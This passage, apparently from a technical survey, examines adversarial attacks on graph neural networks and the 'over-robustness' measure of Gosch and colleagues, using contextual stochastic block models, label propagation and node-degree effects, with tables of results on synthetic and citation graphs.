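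These percentages are the share of nodes for which the budget contains at least one class-changing graph. They don't measure what share of the graphs within the budget change the class. An attack that chose its edges for some other purpose might avoid the class-changing graphs, but the common attacks mostly don't. When Nettack chose the edges at $K = 1.0$, the class changed for 43.6% of nodes with a budget of three edges and for 90.1% with a budget of degree plus two. The gap between Nettack and the $\ell_2$-weak attack became wide only where the features carry almost no information. At $K = 0.1$ and a budget of degree plus two, Nettack changed the class of 63.9% of nodes, compared with 100% for the $\ell_2$-weak attack. Nettack's surrogate model is a poor classifier there and sometimes leads it to add same-class edges.

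Yuan and colleagues ran a similar check on attacks against whole graphs, at $K = 0.5$. The Bayes classifier's accuracy was 92.4% on the clean graph and between 77.4% and 83.2% after five published attacks, depending on the attack. One of them, the 2019 attack based on meta-learning, lowered the GCN's accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, from 72.4% to 65.3%, and the Bayes classifier's by 11.4 points. A conventional test would attribute the GCN's entire loss to its own fragility, even though the Bayes classifier, which is the best classifier for clean graphs, lost more.

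### Whether forged links can change a class

A serious objection to this is that forged citations don't change a paper's subject. In the CSBM, too, a coin toss sets the class before the node has any edges, so an attacker who edits the edges afterwards doesn't change the class. On this view, a GNN that keeps its prediction is right, and the attacker has fooled the Bayes classifier.

Researchers who study community detection, the task of recovering hidden groups from links, take this view in the same family of models. In *Optimal Robust Community Detection*, Hopkins, Hua and colleagues (2026) consider graphs with two communities and no features. An adversary may add or remove a small number of edges, proportional to the size of the graph, and the goal is still to recover the original communities. They prove that a fast algorithm can do this almost as accurately as the best possible method on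 the clean graph. In *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms* (2025), the adversary may rewrite all the edges of some nodes, and the goal is again to recover the original communities.

Neither approach guarantees the correct class for a node that an attacker has completely rewired. The guarantee of Hopkins and colleagues is an average over the whole graph, and it allows only a small amount of tampering. They note that the graph gives no useful information about nodes without links, so some errors are unavoidable even without an attacker. The work on rewritten nodes requires the best achievable error rate only when the share of such nodes is no larger than that rate, so an algorithm could misclassify all of them and still meet the target. The two conventions thus differ on whether the old class or the one the new edges support should count as correct,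 but not on what the edges can reveal after an attack.

The objection is most practical in fraud detection, where a fraudulent account remains fraudulent even if it links to honest ones. In *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019), the attacker controls fraudulent accounts, fake reviews or malware and edits links so that these nodes pass as normal. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026) also considers abusers who create fake accounts and link them as they please, and studies how to find those accounts by checking the true labels of a limited number of nodes.

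In *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026) analysed a CSBM where fraudulent nodes edit their own links but stay fraudulent. Suppose six of a typical fraudster's ten neighbours are also fraudsters, compared with one in ten for an honest user. A fraudster who cuts the links to those six no longer stands out. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim proved that once attackers can make changes of this size to every type of link, no detector does better than one that ignores the graph. They also tested detectors trained on clean data from six graphs. Under attack, detectors that used links did worse than their counterparts without links in 58 of 90 settings.

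An MLP is then the best choice available, even though it is over-robust by the definitions of Gosch and colleagues. Whether it should keep the same prediction when the edges change depends entirely on which class is considered correct.

Gosch and colleagues define the right class as the one that the observed graph best supports, but the graph doesn't record who made each link. The node in the earlier example has one neighbour in its original class and two in the other. If all three links are genuine, the other class has a 58% probability. If an attacker added the two links to the other class, the odds are still 13 to 1 for the original class. No classifier can distinguish these cases using only the graph, so the better answer depends on how common attacks are.

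The Bayes classifier has a weakness as the reference in an attack. It is optimal for graphs that no one has attacked, but the tester attacks every node under test, and anyone who knew that would rely less on the edges when classifying those nodes.

Even if one accepts the objection, over-robust examples still reveal errors on genuine nodes. A GNN gives the same answer whether the links are forged or genuine. The CSBM could have generated any graph the attacker produces, and most genuine nodes with those features and links belong to the other class. A model that keeps its old answer after the attack has not detected the forgery. It classifies the attacked node correctly but misclassifies most genuine nodes that look the same. How much this matters in practice depends on how often such nodes occur.

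In some applications, the node itself changes. Gosch and colleagues mention an attacker who takes over an honest social media account and tries to remain undetected. The profile and old posts still look honest, so the account's new contacts may be the only sign of the takeover. These links are evidence of the change of class, not its cause, and a model that still predicts "honest" is wrong under either reading.

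The two situations can occur in the same network. The attacker in the 2019 work on fraud may also compromise normal users and link them to fraudulent ones. A known fraudster who acquires honest friends should keep the label "fraudulent", while an honest user who suddenly acquires fraudulent friends may need a new label. Even that rule is unreliable, because the honest user may just be careless about accepting friend requests. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* points to evidence that fake accounts in social networks seek out users who are likely to accept them.

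The observed-graph reading fits best where links record what a node is doing now and are hard for others to forge, as when an account's own messages or payments create them. It also suits a new paper whose author actually chose the citations, since a paper that mostly cites theory may well be about theory. The original label is the better standard where something outside the graph has determined the class and links are easy to fake. Examples include fraudsters in hiding and forged citations to a published paper, which is what an attack on Cora would literally involve. In combinatorial optimisation, such as finding the shortest route through a network, the graph itself determines the answer, and as *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* notes, the true label after a change is known.

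A third response is to keep doubtful graphs out of the tests. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) gives the example of medical papers that suddenly cite many linguistics papers, which rarely happens in reality. It adds that if the limit on changes is poorly chosen, defenders who lack the original data cannot know whether the old labels still apply. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* also treats a small edge budget as only a proxy for an unchanged label, but keeps it so that results can be compared with earlier work.

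## How much measured robustness lies beyond the change of class

A tester who knows each node's semantic boundary in a CSBM graph can divide a model's robustness into the part before the boundary and the part after it. Gosch and colleagues did this in 2023 for six GNNs, an MLP and label propagation, and all eight kept some predictions after the node's class had changed.

### From two counts to one score

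Conventional robustness, written $R(f)$, is the average number of edge changes that a model's correct prediction survives, relative to the node's degree:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{v \in V'} \frac{\text{edge changes that } f \text{ survives at } v}{\deg(v)}$$

$V'$ is the set of test nodes with at least one neighbour. Excluding nodes without neighbours, about one node in fifty in these graphs, avoids division by zero.

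Semantics-aware robustness, $R(f,g)$, is the same average, except that the count at each node stops as soon as the reference classifier $g$ changes its answer. Applying the count to the reference itself gives $R(g)$, the highest value that a model can reach before the right class changes. Three scores follow from these quantities:

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}, \qquad R^{\text{adv}} = \frac{R(f,g)}{R(g)}, \qquad F = \frac{2\,(1-R^{\text{over}})\,R^{\text{adv}}}{(1-R^{\text{over}}) + R^{\text{adv}}}$$

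The over-robust share $R^{\text{over}}$ is the fraction of the measured robustness that lies beyond the change of class. The adversarial score $R^{\text{adv}}$ is the fraction of the achievable robustness that the model attains. $F$ is the harmonic mean of the legitimate share, $1 - R^{\text{over}}$, and the adversarial score. It reaches 1 only if the model has no over-robustness and keeps every prediction until the class changes.

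An example is a node of degree 3 at its class centre, with $K = 0.5$, two neighbours from its own class and one from the other. The sum from the previous section gives log-odds of $0.125 + 1.44 = 1.565$. One link to the other class lowers them to 0.125 and a second to $-1.315$, so the right class changes at the second link. If the budget is three changes and the model under test keeps its prediction through all three, its conventional robustness at this node is 3/3. Only one of those changes comes before the right class changes, so its semantics-aware robustness is 1/3 and the over-robust share is $1 - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$. The reference also keeps its prediction through exactly one change, so the adversarial score is a perfect 1. The harmonic mean of 1/3 and 1 is 0.5.

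The over-robust share depends heavily on the budget. With a budget of one change, the same model's share at this node is zero, because the right class hasn't changed yet. With a budget of five (the node's degree plus two), the share is 4/5. Larger budgets also gave larger shares in the experiments, so over-robust shares are comparable only when they come from the same budget.

The share is also a ratio of two averages, not a percentage of nodes. At $K = 0.5$ and a budget equal to the degree, the right class changes for 60% of test nodes, and a model that never reacts to edges is over-robust at each of these that it classifies correctly. Its over-robust share is only 35.6%, because at many nodes most of the budget is used up before the class changes. Nodes with more conventional robustness also count for more in the ratio. If there were a second node like the one above, but with a model whose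 prediction changed exactly when the right class did, the two nodes' shares would be 2/3 and 0, with a mean of 1/3, but the formula gives 1/2.

For the adversarial score, the tester has to run the same attack on the model and on the reference. Otherwise a difference between the attacks would appear as a difference in robustness. The two components of $F$ can still come from different attacks, and Gosch and colleagues usually took the over-robust share from the $\ell_2$-weak attack and the adversarial score from another. They also give a version of $F$ with a parameter $\beta$, for testers who consider one kind of error more serious than the other.

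### The experiment on synthetic graphs

Gosch and colleagues drew ten training graphs of 1,000 nodes each for each of eight values of $K$ between 0.1 and 5. They trained the models on 80% of the nodes and used the rest to choose settings such as the learning rate. They then drew 1,000 test nodes per graph and added each one separately to the training graph, for a total of 10,000 test nodes per value of $K$.

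One of the six GNNs is the two-layer GCN. The other five differ from it mainly in how they combine neighbours.

- SGC is a GCN without the non-linear steps.
- GAT and GATv2 learn how much weight each neighbour should get.
- APPNP first makes a prediction for each node from that node's own features and then spreads these predictions along the edges.
- GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from the average over its neighbours.

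The team tuned each model separately for each $K$ after finding that the default settings from the original papers worked poorly on some of these graphs, especially those whose features carry little information. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The table gives the over-robust share under the $\ell_2$-weak attack with a budget equal to the node's degree, followed by the accuracy on clean test nodes. "+LP" means label propagation runs on top of the model. All values are percentages.

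| Model | Share, $K=0.5$ | Accuracy, $K=0.5$ | Share, $K=1.5$ | Accuracy, $K=1.5$ | Share, $K=3$ | Accuracy, $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 35.6 | 57.2 | 25.5 | 74.3 | 9.9 | 85.3 |
| GCN | 30.3 | 71.5 | 19.8 | 87.3 | 5.2 | 94.0 |
| SGC | 29.6 | 73.5 | 20.1 | 87.9 | 5.2 | 94.3 |
| APPNP | 30.1 | 76.7 | 19.6 | 87.7 | 7.0 | 96.4 |
| GAT | 29.2 | 77.6 | 21.2 | 85.2 | 7.3 | 93.7 |
| GATv2 | 29.4 | 76.7 | 21.2 | 86.1 | 7.5 | 95.3 |
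| GraphSAGE | 32.3 | 70.6 | 22.2 | 86.0 | 8.3 | 95.4 |
| LP | 13.7 | 89.2 | 8.9 | 89.2 | 3.0 | 89.2 |
| MLP+LP | 14.8 | 88.8 | 14.4 | 91.3 | 6.6 | 93.2 |
| GCN+LP | 20.9 | 86.1 | 15.2 | 89.8 | 3.7 | 93.2 |
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 90.3 | 0 | 93.1 | 0 | 97.4 |

The standard deviations of the shares in the table are at most one percentage point, so the gap between the GNNs and LP isn't noise. At $K = 0.5$, about 30% of the robustness that a conventional test would measure in a GCN lies beyond the point where the correct class changes.

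The MLP ignores edges, so the attack never changes its prediction within the budget. The $\ell_2$-weak attack chooses edges without regard to the model, and under such an attack no model can be more over-robust than the MLP at any single node. The MLP's 35.6% is therefore a rough ceiling for the other models, rough because different models classify different nodes correctly. The GCN reaches 85% of this ceiling, GraphSAGE 91%, and LP 38%. When the class of a node changes under this attack, the GNNs behave much more like a model without edges than like the reference.

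As $K$ rises, accuracy goes up and the over-robust share goes down for every GNN. At $K = 5$, the share is 0.4% for the GCN and 1.3% for the MLP. The shares are this low because the features have become so informative that few nodes change class within the budget. They don't show that the models have learned to follow changes of class, since the MLP can't follow any.

Comparing each model with the ceiling removes much of this effect. The GCN's share falls from 85% of the MLP's at $K = 0.5$ to 53% at $K = 3$ and about a third at $K = 5$, so the GCN does follow more of the remaining changes. GraphSAGE's share stays between 84% and 92% of the MLP's at every $K$. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate, so it can rely on them when they are informative. This would explain why its share stays close to the MLP's and why its accuracy reaches 99.4% at $K = 5$.

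Over-robustness is therefore distinct from inaccuracy. At $K = 0.5$ the two go together, and GraphSAGE has both the lowest accuracy of the six GNNs and the highest over-robust share. At $K = 3$, however, GraphSAGE is both more accurate and more over-robust than the GCN. LP has the lowest over-robust share at $K = 3$ but an accuracy of only 89.2%. Because it ignores features, it gives up some classes that the features still support, and the over-robust share doesn't count this error.

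Gosch and colleagues also ran the $\ell_2$-weak attack without a budget, until each model changed its prediction. All the GNNs showed large regions of over-robustness, but LP didn't. Other attacks also reveal over-robustness in GNNs, though the strongest ones reveal much less.

### Why the GNNs miss the change

The reference classifier uses a neighbour's known class. A GNN learns from the known classes during training, but when it classifies a new node, its only inputs are the features and the edges, so it has to infer from a neighbour's features what the link to that neighbour indicates about the new node's class.

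At $K = 0.5$ this hardly works, because even the best possible classifier can identify a node's class from its features alone only 59% of the time. In the worked example, a plain average over the node and its three neighbours has an expected position $0.125\sigma$ from the midpoint between the two class centres. Adding the two links that change the node's correct class moves the expected position to the midpoint. This shift of $0.125\sigma$ is hard to detect, because the random error in an average over six nodes is about $0.41\sigma$, more than three times as large.

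The $\ell_2$-weak attack weakens the signal further by choosing similar-looking nodes. At $K = 0.5$ this choice makes little difference, because nearly every node of the other class already looks similar. The GCN's share was 30.3% with the attack's links and 29.2% with links to randomly chosen nodes of the other class. At $K = 3$ the classes look clearly different, and the choice matters more. The share was 5.2% with the attack's links and 3.4% with random ones.

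APPNP and LP both spread information along the edges by repeated averaging. APPNP spreads predictions it makes from features, while LP spreads known labels. At $K = 0.5$, the over-robust share is 30.1% for APPNP and 13.7% for LP. Since the averaging is much the same, the difference probably comes from what the two methods spread.

### Label propagation, alone and on top of a GNN

LP keeps a table $F$ with one row per node and one column per class, and updates it repeatedly:

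$$F^{t} = \alpha\, D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2} F^{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, Y$$

The matrix $A$ records which nodes are linked, and $D$ contains the degree $d_i$ of each node $i$. Together they give a link between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. In $Y$, which holds the known labels, a labelled node's row has a 1 in the column of its class, and an unlabelled node's row contains only zeros. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each new row comes from the neighbours. Gosch and colleagues ran 50 updates and then gave each node the class with the highest score in its row.

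For a new node, the first update is effectively a vote among its neighbours, with more weight given to those that have few other links. Later updates add the labels of more distant nodes. In the worked example, the vote starts at two to one for the old class, is tied after one hostile link, and is three to two for the new class after the second. If the neighbours have equal degrees, the first update switches class at the same point as the reference.

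Ties probably account for part of LP's remaining over-robustness. When a node has equally many neighbours in both classes, its own features determine its right class, and at $K = 0.5$ they favour the wrong class for about 40% of nodes. LP doesn't use the features, so its prediction depends on more distant labels, which may favour the node's previous class.

Gosch and colleagues combined LP with a GNN using a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2021. The method replaces the zeros in an unlabelled node's row of $Y$ with the GNN's class scores and then runs LP as usual, so the neighbours' known labels can correct the GNN's prediction.

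Whether they do depends on how confident the GNN is. Suppose the node in the example has five neighbours after receiving its two hostile links, each neighbour also has five, and $\alpha$ is 0.7. If the GNN gives the old class 0.8 and the new class 0.2, the first update gives the old class $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.52$ and the new class $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48$. The node keeps its old class although most of its neighbours belong to the new one. If the GNN scores are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the update gives 0.46 and 0.54, and the node switches to the new class.

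This fits the results for GCN+LP, whose over-robust share of 20.9% at $K = 0.5$ lies between the GCN's 30.3% and LP's 13.7%. Across the six GNNs, adding LP at this $K$ reduced the over-robust share by a quarter to two fifths and raised accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points. The accuracy gain makes the reduction more convincing, because making a model's predictions change at random can also lower over-robustness.

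LP alone still had higher accuracy and less over-robustness at $K = 0.5$ than any of the combinations. The GNN adds information from the features, but they contain little at this setting, and the GNN also adds its own mistakes. The best combination there was MLP+LP, with a share of 14.8%, although the MLP alone has the highest share. This is probably because an MLP with nearly uninformative features gives both classes similar scores, so the labels determine the prediction.

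Gosch and colleagues write that adding LP doesn't lower test accuracy. For the GCN, this is true up to $K = 2$. From $K = 3$, the GCN with LP is between 0.8 and 1.3 points less accurate than the GCN alone, but this loss is small and occurs where the edges matter least. The synthetic setting also suits LP unusually well, because every node in the training graph is labelled and so all of a new node's neighbours have a known class. In many real applications, most neighbours are unlabelled.

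### Does the reference know too much?

The over-robust share compares a GNN with a reference that uses every neighbour's class, information the GNN never receives at prediction time. Part of the 30.3% may therefore come from missing information rather than a badly learned boundary. If so, better training could not remove that part.

How large it could be becomes clearer with Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2023), in *Optimality of Message-Passing Architectures for Sparse Graphs*. They derived the best possible classifier that sees only the features of nodes within a fixed number of steps and their distances from the target, but no labels. Their result holds for very large graphs in which the average degree stays small. If the classifier looks one step away and there are two classes, a neighbour $j$ adds to the log-odds of class $y$ the amount

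$$\ln \frac{p\,\rho_y(x_j) + q\,\rho_{y'}(x_j)}{q\,\rho_y(x_j) + p\,\rho_{y'}(x_j)}$$

where $\rho_y(x_j)$ is the probability density of the neighbour's features in class $y$, and $y'$ is the other class. If the features leave no doubt about the neighbour's class, this equals $\ln(p/q)$, or about 1.44 for the 2023 graphs, the same weight that the reference uses. If they fit both classes equally well, it is zero.

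With the parameters of the 2023 graphs, a neighbour whose features lie exactly at its class centre is worth 0.08 at $K = 0.5$, 0.65 at $K = 1.5$ and 1.39 at $K = 3$. So at $K = 0.5$, a typical neighbour gives the best classifier without labels about a twentieth of the evidence it gives the reference.

In the worked example, with every neighbour at its class centre, this classifier's log-odds start at 0.20 and fall by 0.08 with each added neighbour from the other class. Its answer therefore changes at the third link, one later than the reference's. If the attacker instead finds nodes of the other class whose features exactly match the target's, each link raises the log-odds for the old class by 0.08, and the classifier keeps its answer through the whole budget. Its over-robust share at this node is then 2/3, the same as that of the model in the example, even though it makes the best possible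 use of the information available to it. A real attack would fall between these two cases, because the attacker has only about 500 nodes of the other class to choose from and each has 21 features to match.

The objection is therefore right that a model without access to the labels can't avoid all over-robustness. It doesn't explain all of it, however. A GNN can use more than its immediate neighbours, and the pattern of edges contains information about classes even without labels, because nodes of the same class link to one another more often. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2023), in *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, give a threshold for when this information is usable. In terms of the average degree $d$ and the probabilities $p$ and $q$, a graph of $n$ nodes has an edge signal of

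$$\lambda^2 = \frac{n^2 (p-q)^2}{4d}$$

If the sum of this number and a similar one for the features exceeds 1, an algorithm can sort the nodes into the two classes better than chance without any labels. If the sum is below 1, no algorithm can. For the 2023 graphs, the edges alone give about 1.48. The threshold strictly applies only to infinitely large graphs, but it suggests that a good algorithm could partly recover the missing labels from the edges. A two-layer GCN is poorly suited to this because it only uses information from nodes up to two steps away.

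Duranthon and Zdeborová also built an algorithm in which linked nodes repeatedly exchange estimates of their classes. They conjecture that no efficient method does better on large graphs of this kind, and they found that existing GNNs can be considerably less accurate than it. This supports the view that GNNs leave usable information unused, but it is not conclusive, because the algorithm also uses the labels revealed for training, and they measured accuracy, not robustness.

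The 2023 accuracies give more direct evidence. At $K = 5$, the GCN classified 96.0% of test nodes correctly, although a classifier that uses only the node's own features can reach 99.3%. The GCN receives those features too, so missing labels can't explain the gap. The way it mixes the node's features with the neighbours' features lowers its accuracy. This proves that the boundary is faulty at $K = 5$, but not that it is faulty at the low values of $K$ where over-robustness is common.

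GCN+LP has the same inputs as the reference, including the known labels, but still has an over-robust share of 20.9% at $K = 0.5$. Access to the labels is therefore not enough, and a model also has to give them the right weight. Combining the GCN with the labels lowers the share by 9.4 points, from 30.3%, but missing labels may account for more than that, because a better way of combining the two might have lowered it further.

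A cleaner test would add the best classifier without labels as a second reference. Its over-robust share would be the part due to missing information, and the difference between that share and the GNN's would be the part due to a poor boundary. Baranwal and colleagues show that a suitably built GNN can represent the best such classifier for a fixed number of steps, so the comparison would be fair to GNNs as a class. Gosch and colleagues didn't run this test, and the sizes of the two parts remain unknown.

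The distinction matters less to someone who has to rely on the predictions. Whoever trained the model has the training graph's labels, and a GNN that doesn't take them as input gives wrong answers that a simple vote among neighbours would often get right. Gosch and colleagues read their result as a limitation of such GNNs. The 30.3% is sound as a measure of that limitation. It doesn't measure how well the GCN learned from what it was given, and it would be a mistake to expect a better training procedure to bring it to zero.

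### Power-law graphs and later work

Many real networks have some nodes with very many links, but the CSBM produces few. To check whether this matters, Gosch and colleagues repeated the measurements on a second kind of synthetic graph, the contextual Barabási–Albert model (CBA). It generates classes and features as the CSBM does, but each new node forms two links to existing nodes. The chance of linking to a particular node grows with the number of links that node already has, and is about four times as high if it belongs to the new node's class. The resulting degrees follow a power law, with many nodes of low degree and a few of very high degree.

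The quickest way to change the right class on these graphs is provably the same as in the CSBM. Under the $\ell_2$-weak attack with a budget equal to the degree, the over-robust shares were comparable to those on CSBM graphs. Over-robustness therefore doesn't depend on the CSBM's particular distribution of degrees. The check is narrow, though, because the test nodes are new arrivals and nearly all have exactly two neighbours. The experiment never tests the nodes with very many links, which are among the oldest in the graph.

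The CBA graphs also allowed the team to try the degree-distribution test that Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018. The test assumes a power law, so the team had to switch it off on CSBM graphs. On CBA graphs, over-robustness under the Nettack attack was almost the same with and without the test. With a GCN at $K = 0.1$ and a budget equal to the degree, over-robustness was higher with the test on.

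No one appears to have repeated the experiment since 2023. Yuan and colleagues reused its graphs and reference in 2024, and their GCN was about as accurate on the clean graph as the 2023 one. But they didn't measure whether a GNN changes its prediction when the reference does, so the over-robust shares still come from one team's measurements, which used two classes and GNN designs from 2022 or earlier.

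## Why nodes with few neighbours look both fragile and robust

Most nodes in Cora and in the synthetic graphs have between two and five neighbours, so a model's average robustness depends mainly on its robustness at low-degree nodes. Results from two sets of experiments on these nodes seem to conflict.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on undefended GNNs, using the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Nodes with few neighbours were easy targets, while misclassification rates for the nodes with the most neighbours were only 5% to 28%. Attacks that changed features instead of edges succeeded on 94.85% of low-degree nodes and 11.92% of high-degree nodes.

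In 2023, Gosch and colleagues found that nodes with few neighbours can also look robust. They linked papers in Cora-ML to more and more papers on another subject and counted the links needed to change a GCN's prediction. For papers that started with a single neighbour, the median was more than ten.

The attacks in the 2026 benchmark mostly search for the most damaging edges to add, while Gosch and colleagues chose to add edges that disturb a GNN very little. When a node has only one neighbour, the choice of edges can determine whether it looks fragile or robust.

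### One node under two attacks

Suppose each node has a single feature, with one class centred at 0.75, the other at −0.75, and a spread of 1. This is the synthetic model with $K = 1.5$. The target node and its only neighbour belong to the same class, and both have the feature 0.75. A simple classifier averages the features of a node and its neighbours and predicts the first class if the average is positive.

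The table shows what happens as an attacker adds links to nodes of the other class. The second column gives the reference classifier's log-odds of the old class, and the other columns give the simple classifier's average for three kinds of added neighbour.

| Links added | Log-odds of old class | Average, neighbours at −2 | Average, neighbours at −0.75 | Average, neighbours at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
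| 0 | 2.57 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.13 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 2 | −0.32 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 3 | −1.76 | −0.90 | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| 10 | −11.84 | −1.54 | −0.50 | 0.29 |

The classifier is both fragile and over-robust at the same node. If the attacker adds a single neighbour at −2, the average becomes negative while the original class is still correct, so the changed graph is an adversarial example. If the attacker instead adds neighbours at 0.2, the average stays positive however many it adds. The correct class changes at the second link, so every graph from then on is an over-robust example.

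Neither kind of neighbour is rare. Of about 500 nodes in the other class, around 50 have a feature of −2 or lower and around 85 have one of 0.2 or higher. A trained GCN is more flexible than a plain average, and its non-linear step may dampen extreme values. But its prediction still depends on the new neighbours' features, whereas the reference's answer depends only on their classes.

### Fixed budgets and budgets relative to degree

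More neighbours make the average harder to move. If the target has 14 neighbours from its own class, all at 0.75, changing the prediction takes six links to nodes at −2. With three such neighbours it takes two links, and with one neighbour it takes one. Ngo and colleagues gave every node the same budget, from one to five edges. In this example, five edges are more than enough for the low-degree nodes but one too few for the node with 14 neighbours.

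The same reasoning helps explain the attacks on features. When a model averages the features of a node and its neighbours, the node's own features have a weight of 1/2 if it has one neighbour and 1/15 if it has 14. So an attacker who rewrites the words of a well-connected paper changes only a small part of the average.

High-degree nodes look less robust when the number of links needed to mislead the classifier is compared with their number of neighbours. At the node of degree 14, adding six links misleads the classifier. That is fewer than half its degree, and the correct class would not change until the fifteenth link. All the graphs from the sixth link to the fourteenth are therefore adversarial examples, but a budget of five links is too small to include them.

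A small fixed perturbation budget can easily change the right class of a low-degree node. Among synthetic nodes with $K = 1.5$ whose only neighbour shares their class and which the reference classifies correctly, one link to the other class changes the right answer for about 19%, two links for 56% and three for 87%. Among nodes with five neighbours, all from their own class, three such links change it for fewer than 1%.

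Gosch and colleagues trace both the apparent fragility and the apparent robustness of low-degree nodes to the same cause. When a node has few neighbours, its class depends on a handful of edges, so a normal perturbation set contains both adversarial examples and graphs in which the right class has changed. Some successful attacks on low-degree nodes in a benchmark may therefore be cases where the model was right to change its prediction. The number of such cases is unknown for Cora and Citeseer, which have no reference classifier.

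They also measured robustness at each node degree on the synthetic graphs. The number of edge changes that left the reference's prediction unchanged grew linearly with degree, and for $K \leq 3$ the average rarely exceeded the degree. At $K = 1.5$, under the attack that links similar-looking nodes, all the GNNs kept their predictions beyond the point where the reference's prediction changed.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences should concentrate on low-degree nodes, which makes sense for adversarial examples. But a defence that protects these nodes simply by making their predictions harder to change will also make the model more over-robust at the nodes where the right class changes most easily.

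### What dividing by degree does to an average

Conventional robustness divides the number of edge changes a prediction can withstand by the node's degree. If the budget equals the degree, each node contributes at most 1 to the average. Without a budget, dividing by degree gives low-degree nodes much more weight.

If the prediction for a node of degree 1 survives 12 changes and the prediction for a node of degree 10 survives 20, dividing by degree gives 12 and 2. The average is 7, and six sevenths of it comes from the node with one neighbour.

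This also affects the over-robust share. Suppose the right class changes at the second link for the first node and at the eleventh for the second. The legitimate parts are then 1/1 and 10/10, which average 1, so the over-robust share is $1 - 1/7$, or about 86%. Counting edges without dividing by degree gives 11 legitimate changes out of 32, so the over-robust share is about 66%. Both figures are correct, but the first mostly describes the node of degree 1.

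Low-degree nodes can therefore make a model look fragile or robust, depending on the score. They make it look fragile by raising the misclassification rate when a damaging attack has a fixed budget, and robust by raising the degree-corrected average when a weak attack has no budget limit.

### Accuracy without an attacker

GNNs also tend to classify low-degree nodes less accurately on clean graphs. *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) reported that a GCN's error rate drops sharply as degree rises from its lowest values, and that nodes with more neighbours are much more likely to have a labelled neighbour. Hu, Bo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning*, also found lower performance on low-degree nodes in Cora. They give the usual explanation, that a few neighbours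 provide little information and may belong to a different class.

In the one-feature example, if all neighbours share the node's class, the average has an expected value of 0.75 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the degree. The average falls on the wrong side of zero for 23% of nodes without neighbours, 14% with one neighbour, 7% with three and 0.2% with 14. Real neighbourhoods are more mixed, so extra neighbours reduce the error less.

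Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, proved a more general version. Let the lead be the score of the correct class minus that of a given wrong class, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. If the lead is positive on average, the probability that the wrong class wins is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{(\text{average lead})^2}{\text{variance of the lead}}$$

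They then derived a lower limit for $R$ in a simplified GNN that averages over neighbours. With one layer and everything else equal, this limit is proportional to $d/(d+1)$, which is 1/2 at degree 1, 4/5 at degree 4 and 14/15 at degree 14, so most of the benefit comes from the first few neighbours. The limit also rises if the model predicts the node's own class for most of the neighbours, which is more likely when they belong to that class and were in the training set. Because these are only limits on the error, a particular low-degree node can still be easy to classify.

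In the same work, a survey of 38 earlier papers found that explanations for the accuracy gap were often poorly tested and sometimes contradictory. Some papers claimed that the representations of high-degree nodes cluster more tightly than those of low-degree nodes, and others claimed that they vary more. On Citeseer, Subramonian and colleagues found that the representations of low-degree nodes often varied more in a model that uses a plain average, but often less in one that uses a GCN's weights. The theorem is compatible with both results, because it concerns the variance relative to the size of the lead.

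A paper with one citation offers less evidence than a paper with ten, so even the best possible classifier makes more mistakes on papers with few citations. Lower accuracy is therefore not itself a sign of over-robustness, but both problems arise from averaging over few nodes. Some correctly classified nodes start with an average so close to zero that almost any adversarial link changes the prediction, while others start so far from zero that even many such links leave it unchanged.

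Subramonian and colleagues also object to using CSBMs to study the effects of degree, because the degrees within each class become nearly equal as the graph grows. This objection applies when the average degree grows with the graph. It is weak for the 2023 graphs, where the average degree is only about four and degrees vary considerably.

### The experiments on real citation networks

Gosch and colleagues tested for the same pattern on Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer, Pubmed and ogbn-arxiv, a network of 169,343 computer science papers in 40 categories. They compared a GCN, LP and a GCN followed by LP, always on nodes added to the graph after training.

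In one setting, nearly all training papers had labels. The team set aside 40 papers per class for validation and testing and trained on the rest, except on ogbn-arxiv, where they used the standard split by date. In the other setting, which is more common in practice, the models had only 20 labelled training papers per class, in total about 5% of the papers in Cora and 0.3% in Pubmed. The team did not run this setting on ogbn-arxiv.

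When there are more than two classes, adding links to several of them may not give any one class enough support to change the prediction. For each correctly classified test paper, the team therefore chose one other class and added links only to papers of that class, starting with the most similar, until the prediction changed or they had added 128 links. They repeated this for every other class and recorded the lowest and highest numbers of links. Before measuring similarity, they multiplied the features by the GCN's first weight matrix, so that similarity reflected how the model represents the papers. On ogbn-arxiv, they skipped this multiplication, sampled 1,500 test papers and tried only the nearest and farthest classes.

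With many labels, the average number of links needed to change the GCN's prediction for the most robust class was several times the node's degree, at every degree and on every dataset. The effect was strongest on Pubmed. Changing LP's prediction generally took fewer than half as many links, and the GCN with LP fell in between. The table gives accuracy on clean test papers in per cent.

| Dataset | GCN, many labels | GCN+LP, many labels | LP, many labels | GCN, few labels | GCN+LP, few labels | LP, few labels |
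|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 69.4 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 15.8 |
| Cora-ML | 87.1 | 86.7 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 15.1 |
| Cora | 87.6 | 87.8 | 85.4 | 82.3 | 83.0 | 13.0 |
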